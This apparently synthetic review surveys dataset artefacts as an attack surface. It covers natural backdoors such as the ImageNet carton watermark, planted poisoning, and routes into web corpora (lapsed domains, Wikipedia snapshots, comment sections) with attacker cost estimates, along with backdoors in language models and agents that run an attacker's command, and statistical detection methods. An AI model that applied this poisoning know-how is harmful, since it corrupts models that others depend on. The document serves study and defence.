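# Dataset artefacts as an attack surface: finding, testing and reducing the weaknesses models inherit from training data

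## What dataset artefacts are and why they can be attacked

A dataset artefact is a regularity in a dataset that predicts the label (or, for a generative model, the output) but is not part of the task itself. Examples include hospital tags on chest X-rays and the grass behind the cows in most photographs of them. Machine-learning models learn whatever lowers their error on the training data, so they often learn a decision rule that relies on an artefact. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut. It works as long as the artefact accompanies the label. It is also a security weakness, because anyone who can put the artefact into an input has some control over the output.

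A much-cited example is the "carton" class of ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million web photographs in 1,000 classes that developers have long used to train image classifiers. Many of the class's training photographs carry a watermark in Chinese characters, naming a carton factory or a contact there. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) linked the watermark to the class. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2022), Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured its effect by laying a half-transparent line of Chinese characters over every image in ImageNet's validation set, which is kept out of training and used to measure accuracy. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the average probability it gave to "carton" rose from 0.07% to about 7.6%.

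The fall of almost 27 points seems too large for "carton" alone to explain. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found in *Mark My Words* that other classes respond to Chinese characters too, which probably explains the difference. They pasted random seven-character strings onto 998 ImageNet images and checked which class outputs distinguished the marked images from the unmarked ones in 20 networks trained on ImageNet. "Monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" responded to Chinese characters, and in GoogLeNet 285 of the 1,000 classes did. Latin letters, Hindi characters and numerals had a weaker effect, and the classes most responsive to them were ones like "web site" and "book jacket", where writing is part of the object. This contrast is good evidence that the Chinese characters act as an artefact and that the networks are not just reacting to text in general.

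An attacker could use text that only roughly resembles the original watermark. When Li and colleagues varied the text, Korean characters raised ResNet-50's accuracy on real cartons by 34 points, close to the 40 points from their main Chinese watermark, while English and Arabic text raised it by only 4 to 8. Larger models trained on more data were less affected, but none of those tested was immune. The watermark still raised accuracy on cartons by 12 to 16 points for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION, a web dataset of up to two billion images on which some versions of CLIP had trained.

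A watermark pasted onto a picture of a goldfish is a trigger, meaning a feature that moves the model towards a particular output when somebody adds it to an input. A natural backdoor is a trigger that works on a model trained on data nobody tampered with. The watermark is an example because, as far as anyone knows, nobody tampered with ImageNet to make it work. A planted backdoor is a trigger that works because someone put examples of it in the training data or altered the model. Data poisoning is the wider term for adding or changing training examples to change how the trained model behaves.

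The usual measure of a trigger is its attack success rate, the share of tested inputs whose output changes as the attacker wants when the trigger is added. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) compute it by adding the artefact to images from outside the target class and counting the fraction that the model then assigns to that class. The carton watermark would probably score rather low on this measure against ResNet-50, given the average probability of 7.6%, although it is much better at making the classifier give wrong answers than at making it give a particular one.

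Most organisations start with a model that somebody else has pretrained, or first trained, on a large and mostly web-collected dataset (the pretraining corpus). They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their own use. An artefact in the pretraining corpus can therefore affect people who have never seen that corpus, if the shortcut the model learned from it survives fine-tuning. This persistence is called bias transfer.

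*UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, defines an artefact as a pair of a label y and an attribute a for which P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y) in the training data. In other words, knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. This definition also admits features that are relevant to the task, as a beak is to whether a picture shows a bird, so people must also judge whether the attribute is irrelevant to the task. A trained model may rely on only some of the artefacts in its training data, so finding an artefact does not show that the model uses it as a shortcut.

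### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common classes, and every input contains two cues. The genuine cue, such as the object's shape, indicates the correct class in 80% of examples. The artefact indicates it in 95%, the same strength that Li and colleagues gave each artefact in UrbanCars, a dataset they built to study shortcuts. Suppose also that the two cues' errors are independent within each class.

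The most accurate rule then adds up the evidence. Each cue counts towards the class it points to with a weight equal to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is how often the cue is right. The genuine cue gets ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 and the artefact gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Four combinations are possible:

| Genuine cue | Artefact | Share of ordinary data | Total evidence for the correct class | Output |
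|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% | +4.33 | correct |
| wrong | right | 19% | +1.56 | correct |
| right | wrong | 4% | −1.56 | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 1% | −4.33 | wrong |

The model follows the artefact whenever it conflicts with the genuine cue, so the output is always the class that the artefact indicates. On ordinary data this gives 95% accuracy, against 80% for a model that uses the genuine cue alone, and training that rewards accuracy will favour the shortcut. But anyone who sets the artefact decides every output, giving an attack success rate of 100%.

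Real inputs usually offer more than one genuine cue, which makes the attack less effective. Three independent genuine cues of 80% each have a combined weight of 4.16, enough to outweigh the artefact, but only when all three point to the correct label. That happens in 51% of inputs (0.8 cubed), so an attacker who sets the artefact succeeds in the other 49%. Accuracy on ordinary data, meanwhile, rises to 96.8%. A model can therefore be more accurate than the one in the table while an attacker can still control about half its decisions. Experiments on real classifiers find something closer to this partial control.

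*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024), a survey of the field, gives further reasons why models favour shortcuts. A training label gives the correct answer but not how to reach it. The artefact may also be simpler to learn than the real features, or less noisy, as in the table. A very large model can also memorise the few training examples that contradict the shortcut, so those examples no longer push it towards the real features.

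### Why held-out accuracy hides the problem

Developers normally judge a model by its accuracy on held-out data, examples that it did not see in training. These usually come from the same collection as the training data and share its artefacts. In the two-cue example, a held-out set of 1,000 would contain about 50 examples with a misleading artefact. The model gets all 50 wrong and still scores 95%. Only somebody who already suspects the artefact would think to score those 50 separately. A clean held-out set contains no examples of a planted trigger, so separate scoring cannot reveal one.

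ImageNet was unusual in this respect. Li and colleagues found that none of the validation cartons carries the watermark, and ResNet-50 gets only 48% of them right, against 76% over all classes. This shortfall was visible but easy to miss, because 28 points in one class out of 1,000 lowers the overall score by less than 0.03 points. A developer who noticed it could reasonably have concluded that cartons are hard to recognise. The watermark's effect on images of goldfish and pencil sharpeners was discovered only when somebody added watermarks to them.

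### A planted trigger as a spurious correlation

Steinmann and colleagues also give a formal account that covers both accidental and malicious cases. In it, P_gt is the true distribution of observations in the world, and P is the distorted version from which a dataset is actually drawn. The task is to predict target features from input features, only some of which are relevant to solving it in the intended way. A correlation between an irrelevant input feature and the target is spurious, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

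Such a correlation may already hold in P_gt, as with waterbirds, which tend to appear in front of water. Or it may hold only in P, because of how someone collected the data. For example, if a photographer who signs their pictures contributed only waterbirds, the signature will predict "waterbird" in that dataset and nowhere else. A planted trigger creates this second kind of correlation. The attacker introduces a new input feature, f_adv, and adds examples in which it occurs together with the target label. The correlation between f_adv and the target is then high in P but absent from P_gt, so Steinmann and colleagues describe it as the product of an adversarially distorted sampling process.

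A little arithmetic shows how much distortion this takes. Suppose a feature occurs by chance in k training examples, a share q of which carry the target label, and an attacker adds m examples that have both the feature and the label. Then

P(target | feature) = (qk + m) / (k + m).

The rarer a feature is in the clean data, the fewer examples an attacker has to add to link it to a label. For example, a dataset might contain 100,000 photographs in ten equal classes, with a small yellow sticker visible in ten photographs, one of them labelled "horse". Adding ninety pictures of stickers labelled "horse" raises the probability of "horse" given a sticker from 10% to 91%, while the overall share of horses rises only from 10% to 10.08%. If the sticker had been visible in 10,000 photographs, with the same 10% labelled "horse", the ninety pictures would have raised the probability only to about 10.8%.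 A feature that never occurs in the clean data requires the fewest added examples. Only experiments can show whether a model would learn the correlation from ninety examples.

The formula doesn't record who created the correlation or why, so it may be impossible to tell a trigger from an ordinary feature by statistics alone. Recent work on the models themselves is consistent with this. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes poisoned training as teaching the model a shortcut. The trigger shifts an input's internal representation into the region that the model maps to the target label, whatever the input originally showed. Similarly, *Securing Code Understanding* (2026) treats natural backdoors in models of program code as shortcuts learned from clean but biased data. If backdoors and shortcuts are the same thing, defences against one should help against the other. *Bridging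 Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) proposes sharing defences in this way, but notes that only a few studies have approached backdoor poisoning like this.

The equivalence has limits, though. It does not cover an attacker who edits a model's weights directly without touching the data. Triggers can also be conditional. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes triggers that work on only one class. To make them, the programme's test team also placed the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct. The trigger alone then predicts the target label much less well. The combination of the trigger and the original class predicts it instead, and a search for single suspicious features could miss that combination.

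### Exploiting, planting and adversarial noise

An attacker can therefore exploit an existing artefact or plant a new one. Exploiting an artefact requires no access to the training data, but the attacker has to find a regularity the model has learned and accept whatever output goes with it. In the attack that Qraitem and colleagues describe, the artefacts are logos and scraps of text like those common in web-scale image collections, and the attacker only needs to query a model. Planting an artefact requires a way to change the data or the model before deployment, but it lets the attacker choose both the trigger and its effect.

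Whether a backdoor was planted or arose naturally can matter less to the person who has to defend the finished model. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor vulnerability without mentioning its origin. The model must be accurate on normal inputs, and one fixed transformation must push most inputs of the victim class to the target class without changing what a human would say the input is. For example, the word "tomatoes" changed a sentiment classifier's output from positive to negative on 90% of the test reviews in two film-review datasets, although nobody had poisoned the classifier.

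A watermark or a logo exists in the training data before anyone attacks the model. Standard adversarial noise, by contrast, is a perturbation, usually too faint for a person to notice, that an attacker computes against a particular model. The attacker often computes it separately for each input and uses the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. Because the pattern comes from this computation, nobody could have found it by looking through the training set.

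Adversarial perturbations cannot always be cleanly separated from weaknesses learned from data. Some are universal, meaning that a single pattern works on nearly all inputs, much as a trigger does. Tao and colleagues distinguish these from natural backdoors because universal perturbations have no chosen target label and must be imperceptible, but the distinction is fairly thin. They also find their own natural triggers by optimising against the model. One patch, covering 0.9% of the image, made an untampered network assign 93.82% of ImageNet's validation images to a single class. Tao and colleagues attribute such weaknesses mainly to the composition of the dataset, but finding a patch that works does not by itself show what regularity in the training images, if any, it corresponds to. Even ordinary adversarial noise may stem from the data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution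 Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work that traces it to models' reliance on "non-robust features", cues that predict the label but are not dependable.

The intelligence programme met this problem in practice. Reese and colleagues report that backdoors and adversarial examples behave very similarly from the outside, so a small patch that causes strong misclassification could be either. To tell them apart, the test team had to make its models as resistant to adversarial examples as it reasonably could before asking anyone to look for backdoors. Someone examining a model of unknown origin cannot do this, and will need to trace a suspicious pattern back to the training data, if it is available, before calling the pattern an artefact.

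## Who could attack, and how planted data reaches a corpus

A model's exposure to attack depends on who can access its inputs, training data or weights. The table separates four kinds of attacker by what they need and what they can access.

| Attacker | Needs | Can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits an existing artefact | A way to send inputs to the model, and knowledge of a regularity it has learned | Any model with the same shortcut, but only the output that goes with it |
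| Places text or images on the open web | Pages, domains or comment sections that a crawler will visit | Pretraining corpora, and through them every model that developers build on those corpora |
| Contributes fine-tuning data | A place among the people or sources that supply the data | The models that someone fine-tunes on that data |
| Publishes a tampered pretrained model | Control of a model's training or weights, and users who will download it | Everyone who uses or fine-tunes that model |

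An attacker who works through the open web has the widest reach but little control, since they don't know which pages a developer will keep and cannot observe the training. For fine-tuning data, developers often rely on outside contractors. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker could infiltrate this workforce, but adds that researchers have studied this route less. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, classes the publishing of tampered models as a supply-chain attack. The publisher controls the whole training process and doesn't have to get data past a crawler or filter, but people still have to choose to download the model.

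The web route is the hardest of these to assess, because its success depends on what crawlers and filters happen to do.

### Lapsed domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could change the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider with little money could do so. They found two ways to do it, both exploiting how people distribute very large datasets.

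Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each user downloads the images separately, so if a domain's registration lapses, whoever buys it controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and its later users see different content at the same address. About $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of some 400 million captioned images. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and by the day of its release, 0.1% of its images were on lapsed domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

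To find out whether anyone still downloaded the older lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests that arrived. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. To test the effect, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on it. An attacker of this kind cannot edit the captions, so they picked image addresses whose captions already suited the label they wanted. The attack changed the model's label for a chosen image 60% of the time. They looked for signs that somebody had already done this to LAION-400M or to a smaller dataset, and found none.

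The other route was Wikipedia, which many text datasets include. Developers take it from periodic snapshots rather than the live site. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but an edit that is live when its page is copied for a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently. Articles were copied in a predictable order. From past edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get changes to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and their estimates leave out account blocks and limits on editing speed, which would probably lower the figures considerably.

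Both weaknesses have partial remedies. A dataset's maintainers can publish a cryptographic hash of each image, which changes if anyone alters the file, and downloaders can then discard any image that does not match. After Carlini and colleagues reported the problem, the maintainers of six datasets added hashes. However, the check can discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Most of the rest had probably changed for innocent reasons such as resizing. For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed visiting articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back to give moderators time to make corrections. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

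### From a comment to a training corpus

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an attacker could reach this much larger part of the corpus through public comment sections. They estimated the inclusion probability, which is the chance that a piece of text placed on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. It is a product of three terms, each conditional on the ones before it:

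P(included) = P(page is open to injection) × P(text survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

The filtering term itself combines three filters, so the full chain has five steps.

| Step | Share that passes | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Page carries comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Page passes rules on length, repetition and the like | 28.8% | 0.70% |
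| Page passes the check for English | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |

The three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, which gives the final probability of 0.13%. The paper's introduction gives 0.15% instead, but this difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the steps.

The 3.4% comes from a scan of 181,857 Common Crawl pages for signs of comment software. It counts pages with comments, but in a further count from the same crawl, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of such pages accepted comments from people without an account. Restricting the chain to those pages would lower the result to about 0.03%. The chain also does not account for moderators, who may delete a comment before a crawler arrives, and Graf and colleagues acknowledge that sites may have bot defences that a saved page does not show.

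To test extraction and filtering, they simulated the attack without posting anything on real sites. They took crawled pages, replaced the existing comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words, and ran the pages through the tools that Dolma 3's developers had used. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted text and only slightly more, 7.2%, of the pages with their original comments, so they seem to reject most of these pages for reasons unrelated to the planted text. All these results come from one pipeline, and another developer's filters could give quite a different figure.

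An attempt on a randomly chosen page in Common Crawl has about a 1 in 750 (0.13%) chance of success. Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than Wikipedia's entire share of Dolma 3, but that comparison is a little misleading, because an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to affect that many.

The same analysis rules out programmatic advertisements, which automated exchanges sell and place while a page loads, as a route into the corpus. Anyone can buy this space on pages they do not own, but Common Crawl saves each page as the server first sends it, before a browser runs the scripts that fetch the advertisement. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 saved pages, 93% were empty placeholders, and none contained a text advertisement.

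Some crawlers run those scripts, so Graf and colleagues reloaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most advertising slots then filled, but 76% of all slots held a frame from another site. Browsers keep the contents of such frames separate from the page, so text extraction misses them. Fewer than 6% of slots contained readable text, all of it either automatic topic suggestions or stray program code. The extraction term in the chain is therefore effectively zero for these advertisements, however many an attacker buys. Graf and colleagues left out sponsored articles and other advertising that a site's owner puts directly into the page.

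### How many planted documents a backdoor needs

How much an inclusion probability matters depends on how much planted data it takes to change a model. To measure this, Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the main runs, each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data and repeated every configuration three times.

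Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor was intended to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by the perplexity of the output, which is high when text is hard to predict. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, and a rise of 50 was enough to visibly damage the text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's, but this 22-fold difference had little effect on the outcome. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller models also made little difference.

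The figure of 250 applies only to gibberish, which is probably one of the easier behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues also tested a switch from English to German, by resuming training of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo to test whether a trigger could make them comply with harmful requests. In these experiments too, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. For Llama, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the success rate. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining last through realistic post-training, the fine-tuning stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant or agent.

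The yellow sticker example suggests that corpus size matters so little because the strength of a planted link depends on how often the trigger occurs in clean data. Adding clean text that never contains the trigger does not weaken the link, but if the trigger were a common phrase, the attacker would have to plant more examples as the corpus grew.

Graf and colleagues' own training experiments support the same conclusion, although they report planted text as a share of the training data. They pretrained models on web text mixed with planted statements that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a favourable statement than to the same statement with the names swapped. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so we can convert the shares into amounts and compare models given nearly the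 same amount of planted text.

| Model size | Planted share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

Similar amounts of planted text produced similar shifts, even though the planted text's share of the corpus differed tenfold. This is slightly surprising, because ordinary web text also mentions Boeing and Airbus, so a larger corpus should dilute the planted statements. Larger models may offset this dilution by learning more from each example. However, most of the shift in the larger model disappeared after fine-tuning.

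Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned, so each model saw the same amount of planted text. The backdoor made a command-line agent run an attacker's command. After clean post-training, a trigger that looked like an ordinary file path activated the backdoor on 13% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 52% at 1.7 billion and 93% at 4 billion. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command.

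The required number also varies with the behaviour and the setting. Hu and colleagues' poison came to 100 million tokens, more than 200 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. At the lowest rate Hu and colleagues tested, 0.0005% or 500,000 tokens, the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool-call backdoors in agents, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when poison made up almost half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model misbehaved even without the trigger, so the backdoor was no longer hidden.

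An attack can need clean data to work. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the planted behaviour was to answer in German whenever a prompt contained the name Michael. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 poisoned examples alone produced no German answers, but adding clean examples with other names, or no name, made the backdoor appear. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the share of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was poisoned. Presumably the model needs the clean examples to learn that the name is the trigger. Someone who tests suspicious data by training a model on it alone could therefore wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

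Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document threshold with their inclusion probability to estimate the effort a web attack would take. At 0.13% per page, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 planted ones into a corpus. Only 3.4% of those 186,000 pages would carry comments, so the attacker would need roughly 6,300 comments to appear and stay up until the crawl, which an automated campaign could manage.

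However, 250 comments may not have the same effect as Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents, because comments are much shorter. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, or 420,000 in total, whereas a comment of 37.5 words is only about 50 tokens long. If the amount of planted text matters more than the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 surviving comments and would have to try about 6 million pages to get them. Souly and colleagues' experiments do not show which matters more.

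### When the share of poisoned data matters

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study how a given share of poisoned data affects a model's ordinary performance. They do not measure whether a trigger works. Their outcome is the relative rise in perplexity on clean text,

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of a matched clean model) − 1,

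where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens. They trained language models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text mixed with chats in which gibberish or French follows a trigger. The poisoned shares were larger than in most research on backdoors. The damage roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cε^a, in which the exponent a was not a whole number. Both C and a changed with the size of the model and over the course of training.

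A fractional exponent needs explaining because Halder and colleagues prove that the exponent is generally 2 in sufficiently smooth learning problems. In these problems, a fully trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the loss. A little poison shifts the parameters in proportion to ε, so the loss on clean data rises in proportion to ε², and cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage ten-thousandfold.

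To see how other exponents could arise, Halder and colleagues analyse a simpler model that they can solve exactly, a linear regression with P coefficients and D training examples. Each example carries information about only one coefficient. The probability that an example is larger than t is t^(−q), so most are small but a few are very large. The learner caps the influence of any single example at a threshold τ. A high threshold preserves the information in rare, large examples, but it also lets each poisoned example do more harm. They choose the threshold that minimises the total error, and find that this threshold depends on how much data there is per coefficient.

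When P/D stays fixed as the poisoned share shrinks, only a few examples affect each coefficient. Most coefficients are unaffected by poisoned examples. The rest, a share proportional to ε, have too little clean data to outweigh the poison, so their error is of order τ². Leaving out constants, the total error is τ^(−q) + ετ², where τ^(−q) is the error from capping clean examples. The two terms balance when τ = ε^(−1/(q+2)), which makes the total error proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)).

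When data are ample, every coefficient is estimated from many clean and poisoned examples, and the poison shifts each estimate by about ετ. This shift adds to the bias from capping before the error is squared, giving (τ^(−(q−1)) + ετ)². The best threshold is now ε^(−1/q), and the error is proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponent is 1, compared with 1/2 when data are scarce. Cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold therefore reduces the damage a hundredfold with ample data but only tenfold with scarce data. Simulations of the regression matched both exponents.

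The link to language models is more tentative. Halder and colleagues suggest that training time acts as the threshold, because a model trained for a limited time never fully learns the patterns it picks up most slowly. Their argument requires a particular distribution of fast and slow learning directions, and they found numerical signs of it in a 168-million-parameter model. Several other assumptions remain untested, so the experiments on language models support the approximate power law better than they support this explanation of it.

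The theory is compatible with Souly and colleagues' near-constant count because the theory describes damage to clean perplexity, while the count describes how many documents a backdoor needs. A backdoor has to change only what the model does after a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean text. As a share of training data, 250 documents are 22 times smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model than for the 600-million-parameter model. If C were the same for both models, the damage to clean perplexity would be 22 times smaller in the larger model with an exponent of 1, and about five times smaller with an exponent of 1/2, yet the trigger works in both models. These numbers only illustrate the point, since C and the exponent vary with model size and Halder and colleagues warn that their law may not hold at very small shares. Hu and colleagues directly observed working backdoors in models whose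 general performance had not dropped. At 4 billion parameters, their poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, against 58.3% for the clean model.

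## Finding artefacts in the training data

A defender who has the training data can search it for artefacts before training a model. The basic procedure is to list candidate features, count how often each occurs with each label, and pick out those that occur disproportionately often with one label. Search methods differ mainly in what they treat as a feature and in how they separate a real link from a coincidence.

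### Words that give away the label

Much of this work began with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" class). To build the SNLI dataset and its successor, MultiNLI, developers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Although the task can't be properly solved without the premise, the classifier chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI's test examples and about 53% of MultiNLI's. Always guessing the most common label would have scored about 35%.

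To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each class:

PMI(word, class) = log [ p(word, class) / (p(word) × p(class)) ].

PMI is the logarithm of p(class | word) / p(class), so it is positive when the word makes the class more likely and zero when the two are independent. "Nobody" and "no" were associated with contradiction, as were "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity, and "cat", probably because many of the premises describe photographs of dogs. Generic words such as "animal" and "outdoors" were associated with entailment. The instructions may have caused some of this, since their example of an entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors." No single word accounted for much of the data. In SNLI, none of the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of that class's hypotheses.

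PMI does not adjust for how often a word occurs, so a word that appears only once in the dataset gets the highest possible score for the class it appears in. Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to the raw counts, which pulls the scores of rare words towards zero. The choice of 100 is a judgement call, and a different number would give a different ranking.

### A significance test for each word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, replaced this adjustment with a standard significance test. For a given word and label they compute

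z = (p̂ − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0)/n),

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that carry the label, and p0 is the share to expect if the word carried no information. With balanced classes, p0 is one divided by the number of classes. The denominator is the standard error, the typical distance between p̂ and p0 that chance alone produces.

Suppose a set of film reviews is half positive and half negative, and a word appears in 400 of them, 250 of which are positive. Then p̂ is 0.625 and the standard error is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.125/0.025 = 5. A word with no real link to the label has about a one in 3.5 million chance of a z-score this high. The table compares this word with three others, using natural logarithms for PMI.

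| Reviews with the word | Positive | PMI with "positive" | PMI after adding 100 to each count | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (100%) | 0.69 | 0.005 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 18 (90%) | 0.59 | 0.07 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 250 (62.5%) | 0.22 | 0.15 | 5.0 |
| 40,000 | 20,500 (51.25%) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 5.0 |

The last two words have the same z-score, although the most common word has almost no power to predict the label. A z-score measures the strength of the evidence that a word and a label are linked, so a weak link in a very common word can score as high as a strong link in a rarer one. In SNLI, the two words with the highest z-scores for the neutral class were "for" and "to". Gardner and colleagues regard this sensitivity to weak links as an advantage over PMI, because models do learn them. A defender looking for triggers should still check p̂ alongside z, since a word that favours a label 51 to 49 is unlikely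 to control an output by itself.

Testing many words creates false alarms. A word with no link to the label has a 0.135% probability of a z-score above 3, so in a vocabulary of 100,000 words, about 135 will seem to indicate a positive review by chance alone, and about as many will seem to indicate a negative one. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at 1%, each of the 100,000 tests must use a rate of 0.01/100,000, or one in ten million, which raises the z-score threshold from 3 to about 5.2. The word with a z-score of 5 narrowly misses this threshold. It would pass with SNLI's vocabulary of 28,000 words, for which the threshold is about 4.96.

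Even with this correction, Gardner and colleagues found a very large number of words in SNLI that favour a label. Other datasets contain fewer. *CKBP v2* (2023), which introduces a benchmark of common-sense statements that people labelled plausible or implausible, applies the same test to a vocabulary of 3,852 words. It ignores words that occur fewer than 20 times and finds 83 artefacts, none frequent enough to worry its developers much.

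The correction makes the search less sensitive to rare words. In the review example, a word that occurs n times, always in positive reviews, has a z-score of √n, so it needs at least 28 occurrences to pass a threshold of 5.2. A planted trigger will usually pass that threshold. If an attacker puts an otherwise unused word into 250 reviews and labels them all positive, its z-score is 15.8. The yellow sticker from the earlier example, with 91 of its 100 photographs labelled "horse" in a ten-class dataset, would score about 27. But the defender can only calculate this score if "contains a yellow sticker" is on the list of features to count, and there is no ready-made list for images. If a person or a model will check every candidate afterwards, it makes sense to use a lower threshold and accept some false alarms.

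Collecting more data in the same way does not remove artefacts. Gardner and colleagues model a biased collector who starts from data in which a word carries no information about the label and discards a share r of the negative examples that contain it. Of the remaining examples with the word, a share 1/(2 − r) is positive, so discarding 40% of the negative ones produces the 62.5% in the table. More data leaves this share unchanged but shrinks the standard error, so the z-score rises from 2.5 at 100 occurrences to 5 at 400 and 10 at 1,600. A larger dataset will therefore have more words above the threshold even if its collectors were no more biased. A random 24% sample of SNLI had far fewer such words than the full dataset, so the number of flagged words is a poor way to compare datasets of different sizes.

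### Comparing a token with the rest of the vocabulary

*Securing Code Understanding* also uses a z-score, but it is a different quantity with the same name. For each token t in a dataset of program code, it takes x_t, the share of the token's occurrences that fall under the target label. It then standardises this share over the whole vocabulary,

z = (x_t − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the shares of all tokens. A token counts as biased if its score exceeds 3. Gardner and colleagues' test asks whether a token's link to the label could be chance, whereas this one asks whether the link is unusual compared with those of other tokens.

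The two can disagree completely. Suppose that half of all reviews are positive, and that the words' positive shares average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The word at 62.5% scores only 0.6, and even a word that occurs only in positive reviews scores 2.5, so no word can reach the threshold of 3. The method suits rare labels better. If a label's average share is 1% with a standard deviation of 2%, a token at 10% scores 4.5. However, a token that occurs just once, under that label, scores 49.5, so the method has the same problem with rare words as PMI. The threshold also assumes that the shares follow a normal distribution, which they don't when most of them are close to zero.

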